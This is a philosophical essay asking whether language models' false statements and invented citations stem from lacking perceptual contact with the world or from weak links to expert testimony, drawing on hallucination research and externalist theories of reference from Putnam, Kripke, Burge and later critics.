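# Is a language model's truthfulness a matter of deference to experts or of contact with the world?

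## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a very large body of writing, most of it by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer questions on almost any subject, but some of their answers are false or cite articles that nobody wrote. One common explanation is that the models learn mostly from words and have little or no sensory contact with the things the words are about. But people also get most of their words and beliefs from other people, so a rival explanation is that training doesn't connect the models well enough to those who know the subject.

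A user might ask a language model for a source for the claim that a certain drug prevents strokes. The model can misreport a real trial of the drug, saying that strokes fell by a third when the trial found no difference. It can cite a real trial and describe it correctly, although the trial measured only blood pressure and does not support the claim about strokes. This is an unsupported citation. Or it can supply authors, a title, a journal and a year for an article that does not exist, which is an invented citation.

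Someone who blames the missing senses will say that all three failures occurred because the model has never met a patient or a drug, so it can't check its sentences against anything outside the text. But a librarian who has never seen a stroke can find out in a minute whether an article exists, so a lack of medical experience can't explain the invented citation. Someone who thinks in terms of experts will say that medicine has reviewers and indexes that connect claims to the papers behind them, and that the model didn't use those connections. But exposure to expert writing isn't enough, since models train on hundreds of thousands of academic papers, including their reference lists, and still produce false references.

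### How a model learns what to write

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the text is "The cat is on the", and the model might rate "mat" highest. The training procedure compares this prediction with the next token in the document and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the correct token more probable next time. The parameters start out random. After billions of steps the model writes fluently, but it has, as Millière and Buckner put it, "no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful, or inoffensive language".

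The score depends only on what the document contains, so a model that predicts a myth gets credit wherever the text repeats the myth. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Truth machines*, asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, what colour the black box on a plane is. It answered black. (Flight recorders are typically fluorescent orange. ChatGPT got this right two months later.)

Cleaning up the text would not solve the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining leads to errors even when every statement in the training text is true. Their argument compares writing with sorting. Let $V$ be the set of plausible statements that are valid and $E$ the set of plausible statements that are errors. Now make up a test, half of it valid statements from the training distribution and half of it random errors. Any language model can serve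 as a sorter on this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the test that it sorts wrongly, and $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that ordinary pretraining should keep small. Birthdays show how the bound works. Nothing about a person's name gives away the date, so a model cannot sort true birthdays from false ones that it has not seen, and each person has 364 wrong dates to one right one, which makes $|V|/|E|$ tiny. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

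This proof relies on neither the senses nor experts, so it offers a third possible explanation, which defenders of the other two must address. It does not obviously cover citations, though. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce made-up references to articles and books, since these tend to appear more than once in the training text. Yet models do make them up. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles and three different universities, and none got the title or the year right.

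In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model to people's judgements. Raters rank several answers to the same prompt, a separate program learns to predict the rankings, and the developers tune the model towards answers that this program scores highly. This stage does reward truth, but only as far as the raters can recognise it. InstructGPT had 40 raters, who could not have known every subject. Developers also pay experts to write answers for the model to learn from. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun objects that experts can answer only a limited number of questions, while users keep asking new ones. Training can reward correctness directly where a computer can check the result, as with programs and mathematical proofs, but most medical claims can't be checked this way.

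Post-training can make the problem worse. Most tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think this is the main reason confident errors persist.

### Reference, truth and truthfulness

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it stands for. Truth belongs to whole statements, and a minimal account of it is enough here: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Philosophers who write about language models have argued mostly about reference, but a word can refer to something even when the statement containing it is false. Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) gives an example. Luke, who is taking a logic class, has read one sentence about the mathematician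 Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. He texts this to a friend. Luke's message is false because his word "Peano" refers to Peano, and it was Gödel who proved arithmetic incomplete.

The same goes for the drug trial with the wrong result. The model's statement is false of that trial because the trial's name refers to it. The title in the unsupported citation also refers to a real paper, and all the details given about the paper may be true, but the paper doesn't support the claim. Only the invented citation contains a title that refers to nothing. A theory of reference could therefore account for at most one of the three failures, and even then it would explain only what is wrong with the title, not why the model produced it.

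This also blocks a quick argument for the importance of the senses. If a model's words refer to nothing because it has never perceived anything, then its outputs have no meaning, a conclusion that *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends. But a meaningless output is not false, so anyone who blames a model's false statements on its lack of senses must first accept that its words refer to something.

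Truthfulness is the avoidance of false statements, whatever the speaker believes. Honesty is saying only what one takes to be true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write the two as conditions on every statement S, and add a third for a system that believes only truths, which they call undeluded:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
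- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and not deluded will be truthful, but honesty alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness, as Luke shows. Evans and colleagues prefer to hold AI systems to truthfulness because it can be checked against the facts without first settling what, if anything, a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. However, a test of truthfulness doesn't separate different faults. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides false statements into failures of ability and dishonesty, and points out that the usual tests check only whether the answer is correct. A system that never states anything also counts as perfectly truthful, so a drop in false answers means little unless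 one also knows how many questions the model declined.

A hallucination is a confident model statement that is false or has no support. Some researchers use the word only for falsehoods, and others for anything without a basis in the training text or the prompt. The two usages differ when the text itself is wrong. If a model repeats an error from its training text, such as the claim that an aircraft's black box is black, it hallucinates in the first sense but not in the second. The word also wrongly suggests a failure of perception. A model's error is nothing like a person seeing something that isn't there, and the name is no evidence that visual input would reduce such errors.

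### Two kinds of deference

Semantic deference means using a word to refer to whatever experts, or the community, refer to with it. Many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to people who can. The idea belongs to externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Another such fact is the causal chain of earlier uses that links a word to the thing it names. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies externalism to AI systems. Whether a language model's words can refer in these ways is open to dispute, partly because the philosopher Saul Kripke required that whoever picks up a name *intend* to use it as the previous speaker did.

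Epistemic deference means believing something because experts say it. For example, few of the many people who can state Fermat's Last Theorem have worked through its proof.

Semantic deference can occur without epistemic deference. A patient who rejects everything that cardiologists say about statins still uses "statin" for the drugs they call statins; otherwise he would not be disagreeing with them. Citing a source is also different from relying on it. A student can copy a footnote from someone else's essay without having read or believed the article, and a doctor can rely on a textbook for thirty years and forget its title. So a reference at the end of a model's sentence does not establish that the sentence came from that source, or that the model would have answered differently if the source had contained a different claim.

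### The two views at their strongest

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five meanings of "grounding" in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, including referential grounding, which ties words or internal states to what they stand for, and sensorimotor grounding, which ties them to perception and action. "Perceptual grounding" here means a link between words or internal states and sensory contact with what they are about.

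The perceptual-grounding view has prominent defenders. LeCun told an audience in April 2026 that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His remedy is a world model, a system that learns from video, audio and other data to predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, in *From Words to Worlds*, calls today's models "wordsmiths in the dark". Both are talking more about competence in the physical world than about false statements. Nabla, a health-care AI company in which LeCun has invested, connects the two. Its announcement of a partnership with LeCun's new firm lists hallucination among the structural limits of language models and offers world models as a complement.

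I think the best argument for the view is that text can be wrong on a large scale, and people can discover this by observing the world but not by reading more text of the same sort. Munn and colleagues imagine a machine trained only on European writing from before 1500. It would put the Earth at the centre of the universe and keep doing so, because it could never look through a telescope.

Defenders of the deference view reply that hardly anyone checks the world directly. A physician who cites a stroke trial did not examine its patients, and she learned most of what she knows about medicine through testimony, in which one party passes on knowledge or belief by telling another. If that does not make her untruthful, the same dependence need not make a model untruthful. On this view, a model's truthfulness depends on whether its answers follow those of the people who did the checking. Owain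 Evans, the first author of *Truthful AI*, comes close to this position in a dialogue on the Alignment Forum from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3. He suspects that when a model answers without reasoning step by step, it pools many human answers and gives more weight to those that are relevant and resemble reliable sources. Such pooling can be more accurate than most individuals, but it fails where nearly all the human answers are poor, as with the 1500 machine. Evans marks parts of this account as speculative.

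The deference view of truthfulness combines one part from work on reference with another from work on testimony, and the step between them needs a substantial argument. Externalists make their case by showing how little it takes to refer. Luke, for example, manages it with a single false sentence. Because reference is so easy to achieve and survives so much error, it cannot be what keeps a speaker truthful. For deference to do that, the speaker's statements must also change with what competent people have found out, and those people must mostly be right. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models trained on text alone achieve referential grounding, but they explicitly do not claim that these models have any conception of truth or falsity.

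### What each view predicts

If language models make false statements because they lack senses, training them on images and video should reduce those errors, especially about visible and physical things, and ideally even on text-only questions. The deference view predicts that this training would improve answers about what things look like but have little effect on how often a cited trial supports the claim. A failure of ordinary image training would not count against LeCun's world models, because he says in *Learning Abstractions* that cutting video into little squares and feeding them to a model as if they were words does not work well.

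On the deference view, a model trained on better sources should make fewer false statements, and it should side with a reliable source against a larger number of unreliable ones. On the perceptual view, expert text gives the model more to repeat but doesn't make it any better at noticing when the experts are mistaken. Adding expert text usually also means repeating facts, and on the statistical account repetition alone should reduce errors, so a fair experiment has to vary the source while keeping the number of repetitions fixed.

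Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. *Truthful AI* listed retrieval from trusted sources among its remedies, and the deference view predicts large gains from it if the documents are good and the model follows them. The perceptual view predicts that the model will repeat any errors in the documents. On either view, searching a library catalogue could eliminate most invented citations, because the catalogue shows whether an article exists. Unsupported citations are a harder test because the model has to work out what the paper found and whether that bears on the claim.

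## Thought experiments on how words get their reference

The deference view takes its central idea from a few thought experiments that the American philosophers Hilary Putnam, Saul Kripke and Tyler Burge put forward in the 1970s. Kripke argued against descriptivism, the theory that each speaker associates a description with a name and the name refers to whatever fits it. Putnam rejected the assumption that a speaker's psychological state determines what the speaker's words are true of. Burge rejected individualism about the mind, the view that what a person thinks can be explained by looking at that person alone. On these older views, other people have little to do with what a speaker means.

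### Water, elms and gold

Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, argued that two people can be in exactly the same psychological state while a word's extension, the set of things it is true of, differs between them. His best-known case is Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same. People there speak English and call it "water". The story is set in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth share every belief, feeling and silent thought. Yet Oscar's "water", Putnam argues, was true only of H₂O, and his counterpart's only of XYZ. If a traveller had handed Oscar a glass of XYZ and he had called it water, he would have been wrong, although scientists would have needed about fifty years to discover the mistake.

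Nobody in this story defers to an expert, since, as Putnam says, there were no experts on water in 1750. "Water" refers to H₂O because that is the liquid people on Earth had been pointing at when they used the word, and the word covers anything that is the same liquid. Contact with the world therefore matters to reference here, but the case requires only that the community as a whole has had contact with its lakes and wells, not that each speaker has.

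Putnam brings in experts with the example of the elm and the beech. He can't tell the two trees apart and says his idea of one is exactly the same as his idea of the other, yet his "elm" refers only to elms. If the two words were switched on Twin Earth, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Putnam there would mean beeches when he said "elm". The two speakers differ only in which trees the people around them call "elms". Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

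Putnam explains the elm example by what he calls the division of linguistic labour. Everyone to whom gold matters needs the word "gold", including people who only wear a ring, but they don't all need to be able to tell gold from its imitations, because others in the community can. Putnam's hypothesis is that every linguistic community has at least some terms whose criteria are known to only some of the people who acquire them, and that everyone else's use of those terms depends on a structured cooperation with those people. He doesn't extend this to all words. "Chair" involves no such division, and neither did "water" before chemistry.

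Putnam denies that "gold" refers to whatever the experts call gold. He imagines a piece of metal that a modern laboratory could easily distinguish from gold, but that nobody in Archimedes' day could have. Archimedes would have called it gold, and on Putnam's view he would have been wrong, because his word covered only metal with the same hidden structure as ordinary gold. Experts can therefore identify gold without their judgment determining what counts as gold. A speaker who faithfully repeats the best experts will still refer to gold, but will say false things wherever the experts are mistaken.

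### Gödel, Feynman and an aardvark

Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, given as lectures in 1970 and published as a book in 1980, is mainly about names. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Ordinary speakers believe just what they did before. According to descriptivism, people who say "Gödel" would then have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke thinks they would plainly be talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

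Kripke also gives examples that need no invented story. An ordinary person who can say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" has no description that singles Feynman out, but still uses the name to refer to him. People who believe that Einstein invented the atomic bomb have a false belief about Einstein rather than a true belief about somebody else.

Kripke offers a picture of reference based on how names spread, rather than on descriptions. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him, and the name passes from link to link down a causal chain. What the name refers to depends on the actual route, whatever the speaker remembers of it. Someone may think he got the name "Cicero" from Jones, who uses it for a German spy, but if he really got it from people who were talking about the Roman orator, he refers to the orator.

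A causal route is not enough by itself. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, his use of the name traces back to the emperor, but it refers to the aardvark. Kripke therefore requires that people who learn a name intend, when they learn it, to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. That person needn't be an expert. In the addenda to *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke rejects the proposal that a layman's "Gödel" names the man to whom the experts attribute the theorem. If the experts had found out that Schmidt proved it and the layman hadn't heard, the proposal would wrongly make his "Gödel" refer to Schmidt.

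Kripke's picture requires very little sensory contact. The person who first names a thing has usually encountered it, but not always. If the astronomer Leverrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he did so by describing it as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain others.

### Arthritis in the thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) extended the argument from words to beliefs in three steps. In the first, a man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, for example that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

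In the second step, Burge keeps the man's body, his sensations and every word he has ever heard the same, up to the moment he reports his fear to the doctor. Burge changes only the community, so that doctors, dictionary makers and informed laypeople use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments as well, including the one in the man's thigh. In the third step, Burge concludes that the man in this second situation has no beliefs about arthritis, since neither "arthritis" nor any other word he knows means arthritis.

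So the same sentence, spoken by the same man with the same evidence, is false in one community and true in the other. This case comes closer than the others to making truth depend on other people, but the community's usage changes only which claim he is making, not what is wrong with his leg.

McKinsey questions whether the argument shows that the contents of a person's beliefs depend on his social surroundings. One objection is that the man always had his own, wider notion of arthritis, under which he did have "arthritis" in his thigh. His reaction to the doctor counts against this. If he had meant something else by the word, he could have answered that they were talking about different things, but he thought he had been wrong.

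### Whether speakers have to defer to experts

Many later philosophers concluded from Putnam and Burge that a layperson can share the meaning of words like "arthritis" or "elm" only by deferring to experts. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference without Deference*, argue that neither Putnam nor Burge held this view and that it is false.

The word "deference" does not occur in Putnam's paper or in Burge's. When Putnam writes that a speaker can "rely on a special subclass of speakers", Cappelen and Deutsch take him to mean only that people who want to know whether a ring is gold may have to ask someone. That is epistemic deference, which nobody disputes. Burge stipulates that "arthritis" means something else in the second community. He could have made the same point with a name, without involving experts. Suppose all Max knows about Alfred is that he is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's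 identical twin had received the name and taken the job, Max's inner life could have been exactly the same, but his word "Alfred" would have referred to the twin.

Their reading of Putnam omits his claim that, for words subject to the division of labour, only the state of the whole linguistic community fixes the extension. This is a claim about reference and goes beyond the advice to have one's ring tested, but it sets no condition on what each speaker must think or intend.

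To show that there is no such condition, Cappelen and Deutsch describe people who fail to defer and still refer:

- Some people want to defer to experts on arthritis but pick the wrong ones, such as religious gurus who they think have mystical insight into disease.
- Some know perfectly well who the experts are and refuse to defer to them, because they see experts as cogs in a machinery of repression.
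- Sometimes there are no experts. Nobody is an expert on tallness, yet people talk about it without difficulty. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if it had crashed, the word "quotation" would still have referred to quotation.

In each case, the speaker has odd beliefs about experts or there are no experts, and the word still refers to the same thing. This should be familiar to anyone who accepts Kripke's verdict on the Gödel case, since he argued that a name can refer to someone even when the speaker is ignorant or mistaken about them.

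They also raise the question of who the experts are. A leading specialist in Beijing who speaks only Mandarin knows a great deal about arthritis, but she has never used the English word and can hardly determine what it means. A linguist may know everything about the word's history but nothing about joints. A doctor who speaks English is the obvious candidate, but the best specialist in the world might have learned English late and think that "arthritis" also covers ailments outside the joints. It would be strange if her mistake determined what the word means for everyone else. Defenders of deference could reply that the experts are doctors who use the word correctly. But this assumes a correct use from the start, so the experts can't be what determines it.

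The puzzle is a problem for any theory that picks out individual experts, but less so for the idea that professional usage matters in the aggregate. One specialist's mistake doesn't change what "arthritis" refers to, but if all doctors, dictionaries and informed laypeople applied the word to ailments of the thigh, it would cover those ailments too, as it does in Burge's second community.

### The intention to keep a name's reference

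Kripke's requirement is weaker, since someone who learns a name need only intend to use it as the person they learned it from did. Cappelen and Deutsch reject this too. They imagine Alfred the Anarchist, who asks his neighbour about the noise at night and is told that it comes from her newborn, Alpha. Alfred has read Kripke and has trained himself never to form the intention Kripke describes, because he wants to decide for himself what he means. When he then says, "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much," he still seems to be talking about the baby.

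A defender can answer that Alfred's behaviour shows he defers, whatever he says. Cappelen and Deutsch reply that Alfred can avoid any behaviour the defender names as the mark of deference. This reply is weaker than the original example, which works because Alfred still wants to talk about the baby next door. If he used "Alpha" for whichever child he liked and accepted no correction, he would be hard to distinguish from the owner of the aardvark. The example does refute the demand for an intention that is explicitly about reference, but that demand was too strong anyway. In *Outsourcing Concepts*, O'Madagain points out that young children come to believe that electricity is dangerous because others tell them so, though they very probably have no concept of reference or meaning.

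The British philosopher Gareth Evans raised the opposite difficulty. "Madagascar" was once a native name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island, and it names the island today. The reference changed even though he intended to follow local usage, as Kripke's account requires.

In the addenda, Kripke answers that a present intention to refer to the island, now shared by a great many speakers, overrides the distant link to native usage. He admits that this needs more work. Cappelen and Deutsch object that even if a new intention can break a chain, it doesn't follow that every link needs an intention to preserve it, as Kripke requires. They add that Kripke thinks a present intention often doesn't change what a name refers to. Someone who sees Jones in the distance, takes him for Smith and says "Smith is smoking a pipe" wants to talk about the man he sees,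 but "Smith" still refers to Smith.

Other philosophers have tried to repair the causal picture, and Michaelson (2022) defends a version meant to accommodate such switches in reference. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century, long after Marco Polo's death, and explains the difference from the Gödel case by distinguishing beliefs about a particular thing from beliefs about whatever fits a description. The distinction plausibly applies because sailors and mapmakers dealt with an actual island, while the student who has heard of Gödel has only the phrase "whoever proved the theorem". If so, contact with the world can change what a word refers to, though it did not make Marco Polo's own report about the name any more accurate.

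### Deference as a social practice

The best defence of deference does not require speakers to privately intend to defer. Engelhardt (2019), in *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology* ("DoLL" is his abbreviation for the division of linguistic labour), treats deference as a pattern in a community's behaviour. He quotes the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who writes that externalism "does not depend on my intention to defer". His own example is "fruit". English speakers defer to botanists for the botanical term and to legal authorities for the legal term, so tomatoes are not fruit in American law and carrots are fruit in European Union law. Both places have botanists, so what "fruit" refers to in a given use can depend on whom the community follows, not just on whether some people can recognise fruit.

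This version survives most of the counterexamples. The man who trusts gurus and the woman who trusts nobody both picked up the word "arthritis" from people around them who broadly follow doctors in using it. The puzzle about experts also becomes easier, because the relevant people are the ones whom others in fact follow. However, Cappelen and Deutsch suspect that more people defer to impostors than to real experts. If a whole community took its views of arthritis from gurus and the word still referred to the joint disease, a pattern of deference would not fix reference either. A defender would have to say that such a community defers to the gurus epistemically but not semantically, meaning that it believes what they say about arthritis, but they have not changed which disease the word refers to.

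O'Madagain also explains why people would want words that they only half understand. He compares such words to the notebook of a forgetful man who writes down the way to the museum and looks it up later. Other people's minds can store the knowledge behind a word, which lets everyone handle far more subjects than they could master alone. But the speaker has to be able to reach that knowledge. If a neighbour tells a man that artichokes cure arthritis, he can ask a grocer which ones are the artichokes, even if he knows only that they are vegetables. If an Uzbek neighbour tells him the same thing in Uzbek, he may be sure that she is right and still have no idea what to buy. This access is more useful for truthfulness than reference alone, because a speaker who can consult the people who have the knowledge behind his words has some way of finding his mistakes. Theories of testimony address whether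 he should believe what they tell him.

Engelhardt has a worry about the theory he himself supports. In Putnam's examples, people who know less always defer to people who know more, as when ring-wearers rely on assayers, but nothing in the social mechanism guarantees this. A community can defer to its highest caste, a privileged race or gender, or a religious order, whose usage will then fix what the community's words mean. Engelhardt argues that this happens in societies shaped by patriarchy and white supremacy, and that theories which leave it out help to hide it. His argument is about theories of meaning, but it also creates a problem for the deference view of truthfulness. If the people whose usage counts hold their position through power, a speaker who follows them closely will use words with the community's meanings, but there is no particular reason to expect the speaker's statements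 to be true.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Most of these arguments depend on readers agreeing about what a word refers to in a story. Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, tested whether people agree. They suspected that judgements about reference might differ between East Asians and Westerners, because earlier work in cultural psychology had reported differences in thinking between the two groups. They compared 31 Western students at Rutgers University in New Jersey with 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, all of whom read the stories in English.

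Two of the stories were modelled on the Gödel case, one with Western names and one with Chinese names. After each, the students had to say whether a person who uses the name is talking about the real discoverer or about the man who took the credit. Kripke's answer is the man who took the credit. The American students gave this answer a little over half the time (an average of 1.13 out of 2) and the Hong Kong students just under a third of the time (0.63 out of 2). The groups did not differ significantly on two further stories, modelled on Kripke's remark that the prophet Jonah could be a real person even if everything in the biblical tale about him is legend.

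The disagreement within each group is at least as striking as the difference between the groups. Nearly half of the American answers contradicted a verdict that Kripke had presented as obvious.

Critics argued that the question was ambiguous. "Who is he talking about?" can mean whom the name refers to or whom the speaker has in mind, and it can be answered from the speaker's point of view or from that of a reader who knows about the fraud. Later experiments showed that this ambiguity had affected Westerners' answers. But researchers who controlled for it in a new comparison of Americans and Japanese still found a difference, so it doesn't explain the whole result. The variation therefore appears to be real, although we can't conclude much about whole cultures from small samples of students.

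Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that judgements about reference vary. Mallon, Machery and colleagues, in *Against Arguments from Reference*, conclude that philosophers should stop deriving substantial conclusions from theories of reference, because those theories rest on judgements that vary across cultures and between individuals. The philosopher Michael Devitt and others criticised both the experiment and the conclusions. Machery, Mallon and colleagues replied in *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?* that most of the critics had misunderstood what they were arguing for. In Kripke's defence, his case also rests on Feynman and Einstein, ordinary examples that need no invented fraud. A survey about Schmidt does not show that people would disagree about those examples, or about the elm, which is also an ordinary one. But Mallon and colleagues object to the sort of argument that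 infers how much a machine's statements are worth from whether its words refer.

Even if everyone agreed about every case, these thought experiments would have a further limit when applied to truthfulness. Kripke tells his readers that Schmidt proved the theorem, and Putnam tells his that the liquid is XYZ, but the people in the stories don't know these facts, and the stories include no way for them to find out.

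## Arguments over whether a language model's words refer

The sceptical case is older than language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem in the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, someone who knows no language at all tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more strings of shapes, and the learner can keep looking up entries for ever without learning what any of them stands for. Harnad concluded that the symbols in such programs had no meaning of their own, only the meaning people read into them. He proposed connecting the symbols to representations that come from the senses.

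The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller posed the problem for language models in a 2020 thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it works out which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller argue that because the octopus has never been on land, it can't connect the word "coconut" to coconuts and doesn't know what the word means. They also predicted that the islanders would discover the deception if one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult, because the octopus couldn't give a sensible answer.

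Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often give plausible replies to questions of this sort. The failed prediction doesn't refute the argument, because a system with no link to coconuts could still give a fluent answer about catapults. A better objection is that Bender and Koller were mainly asking whether a system could learn or understand meanings from text. A word can refer to something even if the speaker hardly knows what that thing is, as Putnam's "elm" did.

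### Luke's one false sentence

Mandelkern and Linzen base their reply to the sceptics on this gap between understanding a word and referring with it. They begin by imagining a picnic where ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A text message with the same words then arrives from Luke, a logic student. Luke's message is about Peano, but the trail isn't about anybody.

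Luke's knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference. That one false sentence is all he has ever read about the man. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial description of Peano fits Gödel instead. He could even be wrong that people in Peano's day called him Peano. If both men had gone by "Georg Kreisel" while they were alive, and later writers had given them the names we use, Luke would still be referring to Peano.

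According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, and the ants do not. So if a model trains on the sentence Luke read and then makes the same false claim, its word "Peano" will refer to Peano, provided the model belongs to that community too. The sceptic objects that a model receives only strings of symbols. But these strings already have a history of use, and Luke has no access to that history either.

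The question then is whether a model can belong to a community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen note in favour that chatbots talk with people in ordinary ways. Models can also learn the usual inferences that membership may require, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", because these are links between words. Intentions are a more serious difficulty. Requiring speakers to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs would be too strong, since Luke would then refer to Gödel. A more modest requirement is an implicit intention to use the word as the community does, which small children have and ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have this intention, and so whether they belong to the community.

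Harnad's supporters can also reply that although Luke has never met Peano, he has met people and counted things. He therefore understands "proved" and "arithmetic" through a lifetime of contact with the world, which a model lacks. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and Luke's sentence about Peano. They expect most people to accept that Izzy is referring to Peano. The case weakens the claim that reference needs a rich sensory life. It gives less support to the claim that models refer, because Izzy has a human brain and evidently wants something. Someone who thinks reference depends on intentions can accept that Izzy refers to Peano and still deny that a model does.

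### Joining a chain without intending to

The philosopher Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model's words can refer without the intention. He assumes that models have no mental states. His counterpart to Luke is Martha, who has lived for years with an isolated people in the South Pacific. She first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. She can then ask whether this is true, or whether Obama is still alive, and her questions will be about Obama.

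Koch separates fixing a name's reference from passing the name on. A model that has only text can't fix a reference by pointing at something, but it seldom needs to, because people have already fixed the reference of nearly every name it uses. Koch thinks Kripke required an intention for passing a name on only to exclude people who knowingly depart from the usual use, such as someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon". Once people have learned a name, they mostly use it automatically, so it is enough that they form no intention to use it differently. When they first learn it, something has to connect their future use to past use. Koch argues that the training procedure does this for a model, as an intention does for a person, since developers build models to use words as the training text uses them. He extends the argument to words like "water", "tiger" and "money", which people can introduce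 by pointing to samples and which then cover whatever is of the same kind.

Koch slightly overstates his case when he says that the design of language models prevents aardvark cases. A user can tell a chatbot to call his aardvark Napoleon for the rest of the conversation, and it will. But this only shows that an instruction can override a name's usual reference, much as a person's decision can, and it doesn't undermine Koch's main argument.

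That argument also shows that reference contributes little to truthfulness. The procedure that keeps a model's use of words in line with its training text also leads it to repeat the mistakes in that text. InstructGPT used "black box" as many people do when it wrongly answered that the black box on a plane is black.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever drop the intention for a more general reason. In *Making AI Intelligible* they argue that philosophers designed their theories of reference around human beings and should remove the parts that reflect only human habits. They start from Gareth Evans's proposal that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it, meaning the object that most of the information came from, however much of it is false. In their version, as *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* quotes it, a system can denote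 the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Koch suggests that in a language model this information might be statistics about which words surround a name. The statistics come from people's writing, so one can trace them back through the writers to whatever the writers had learned about.

This principle complicates Luke's case. The only thing he associates with "Peano" is the incompleteness proof, and that information arguably comes from what Gödel did, with the wrong name attached. If Gödel is its dominant source, then Luke's message is about Gödel and is true. A model trained on a whole library would have taken in many sentences about Peano's axioms and his career in Turin, so Peano would be the dominant source of its information and the same sentence from the model would be false. Two externalist theories can therefore disagree about whether a statement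 is true. This is likely to happen only where the information behind a name is very thin or badly mixed up, as it may be for obscure people with common names.

Common names also cause trouble for the principle. The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye point out in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text with this name is about the boxer, the principle implies that the name refers to the boxer even when a chatbot gives some other Muhammad his credit score. The principle as it stands covers only information from training, so the natural repair is to count what the user has typed as well.

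### Oxygen and the chemists

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues against what he calls naive externalism, the idea that a word's history is enough to fix what it refers to, regardless of anyone's intentions. He thinks Mandelkern and Linzen's optimism about models depends on this idea, though they don't explicitly endorse it.

His objection uses a theory of explanation on which explaining why something happened means explaining why it happened rather than something else, and requires citing a difference between the two. For example, paresis is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis can get, and only about one in ten of them do. If John has paresis and his friends José and Maryan don't, the fact that John had untreated syphilis and they didn't can explain this, even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis.

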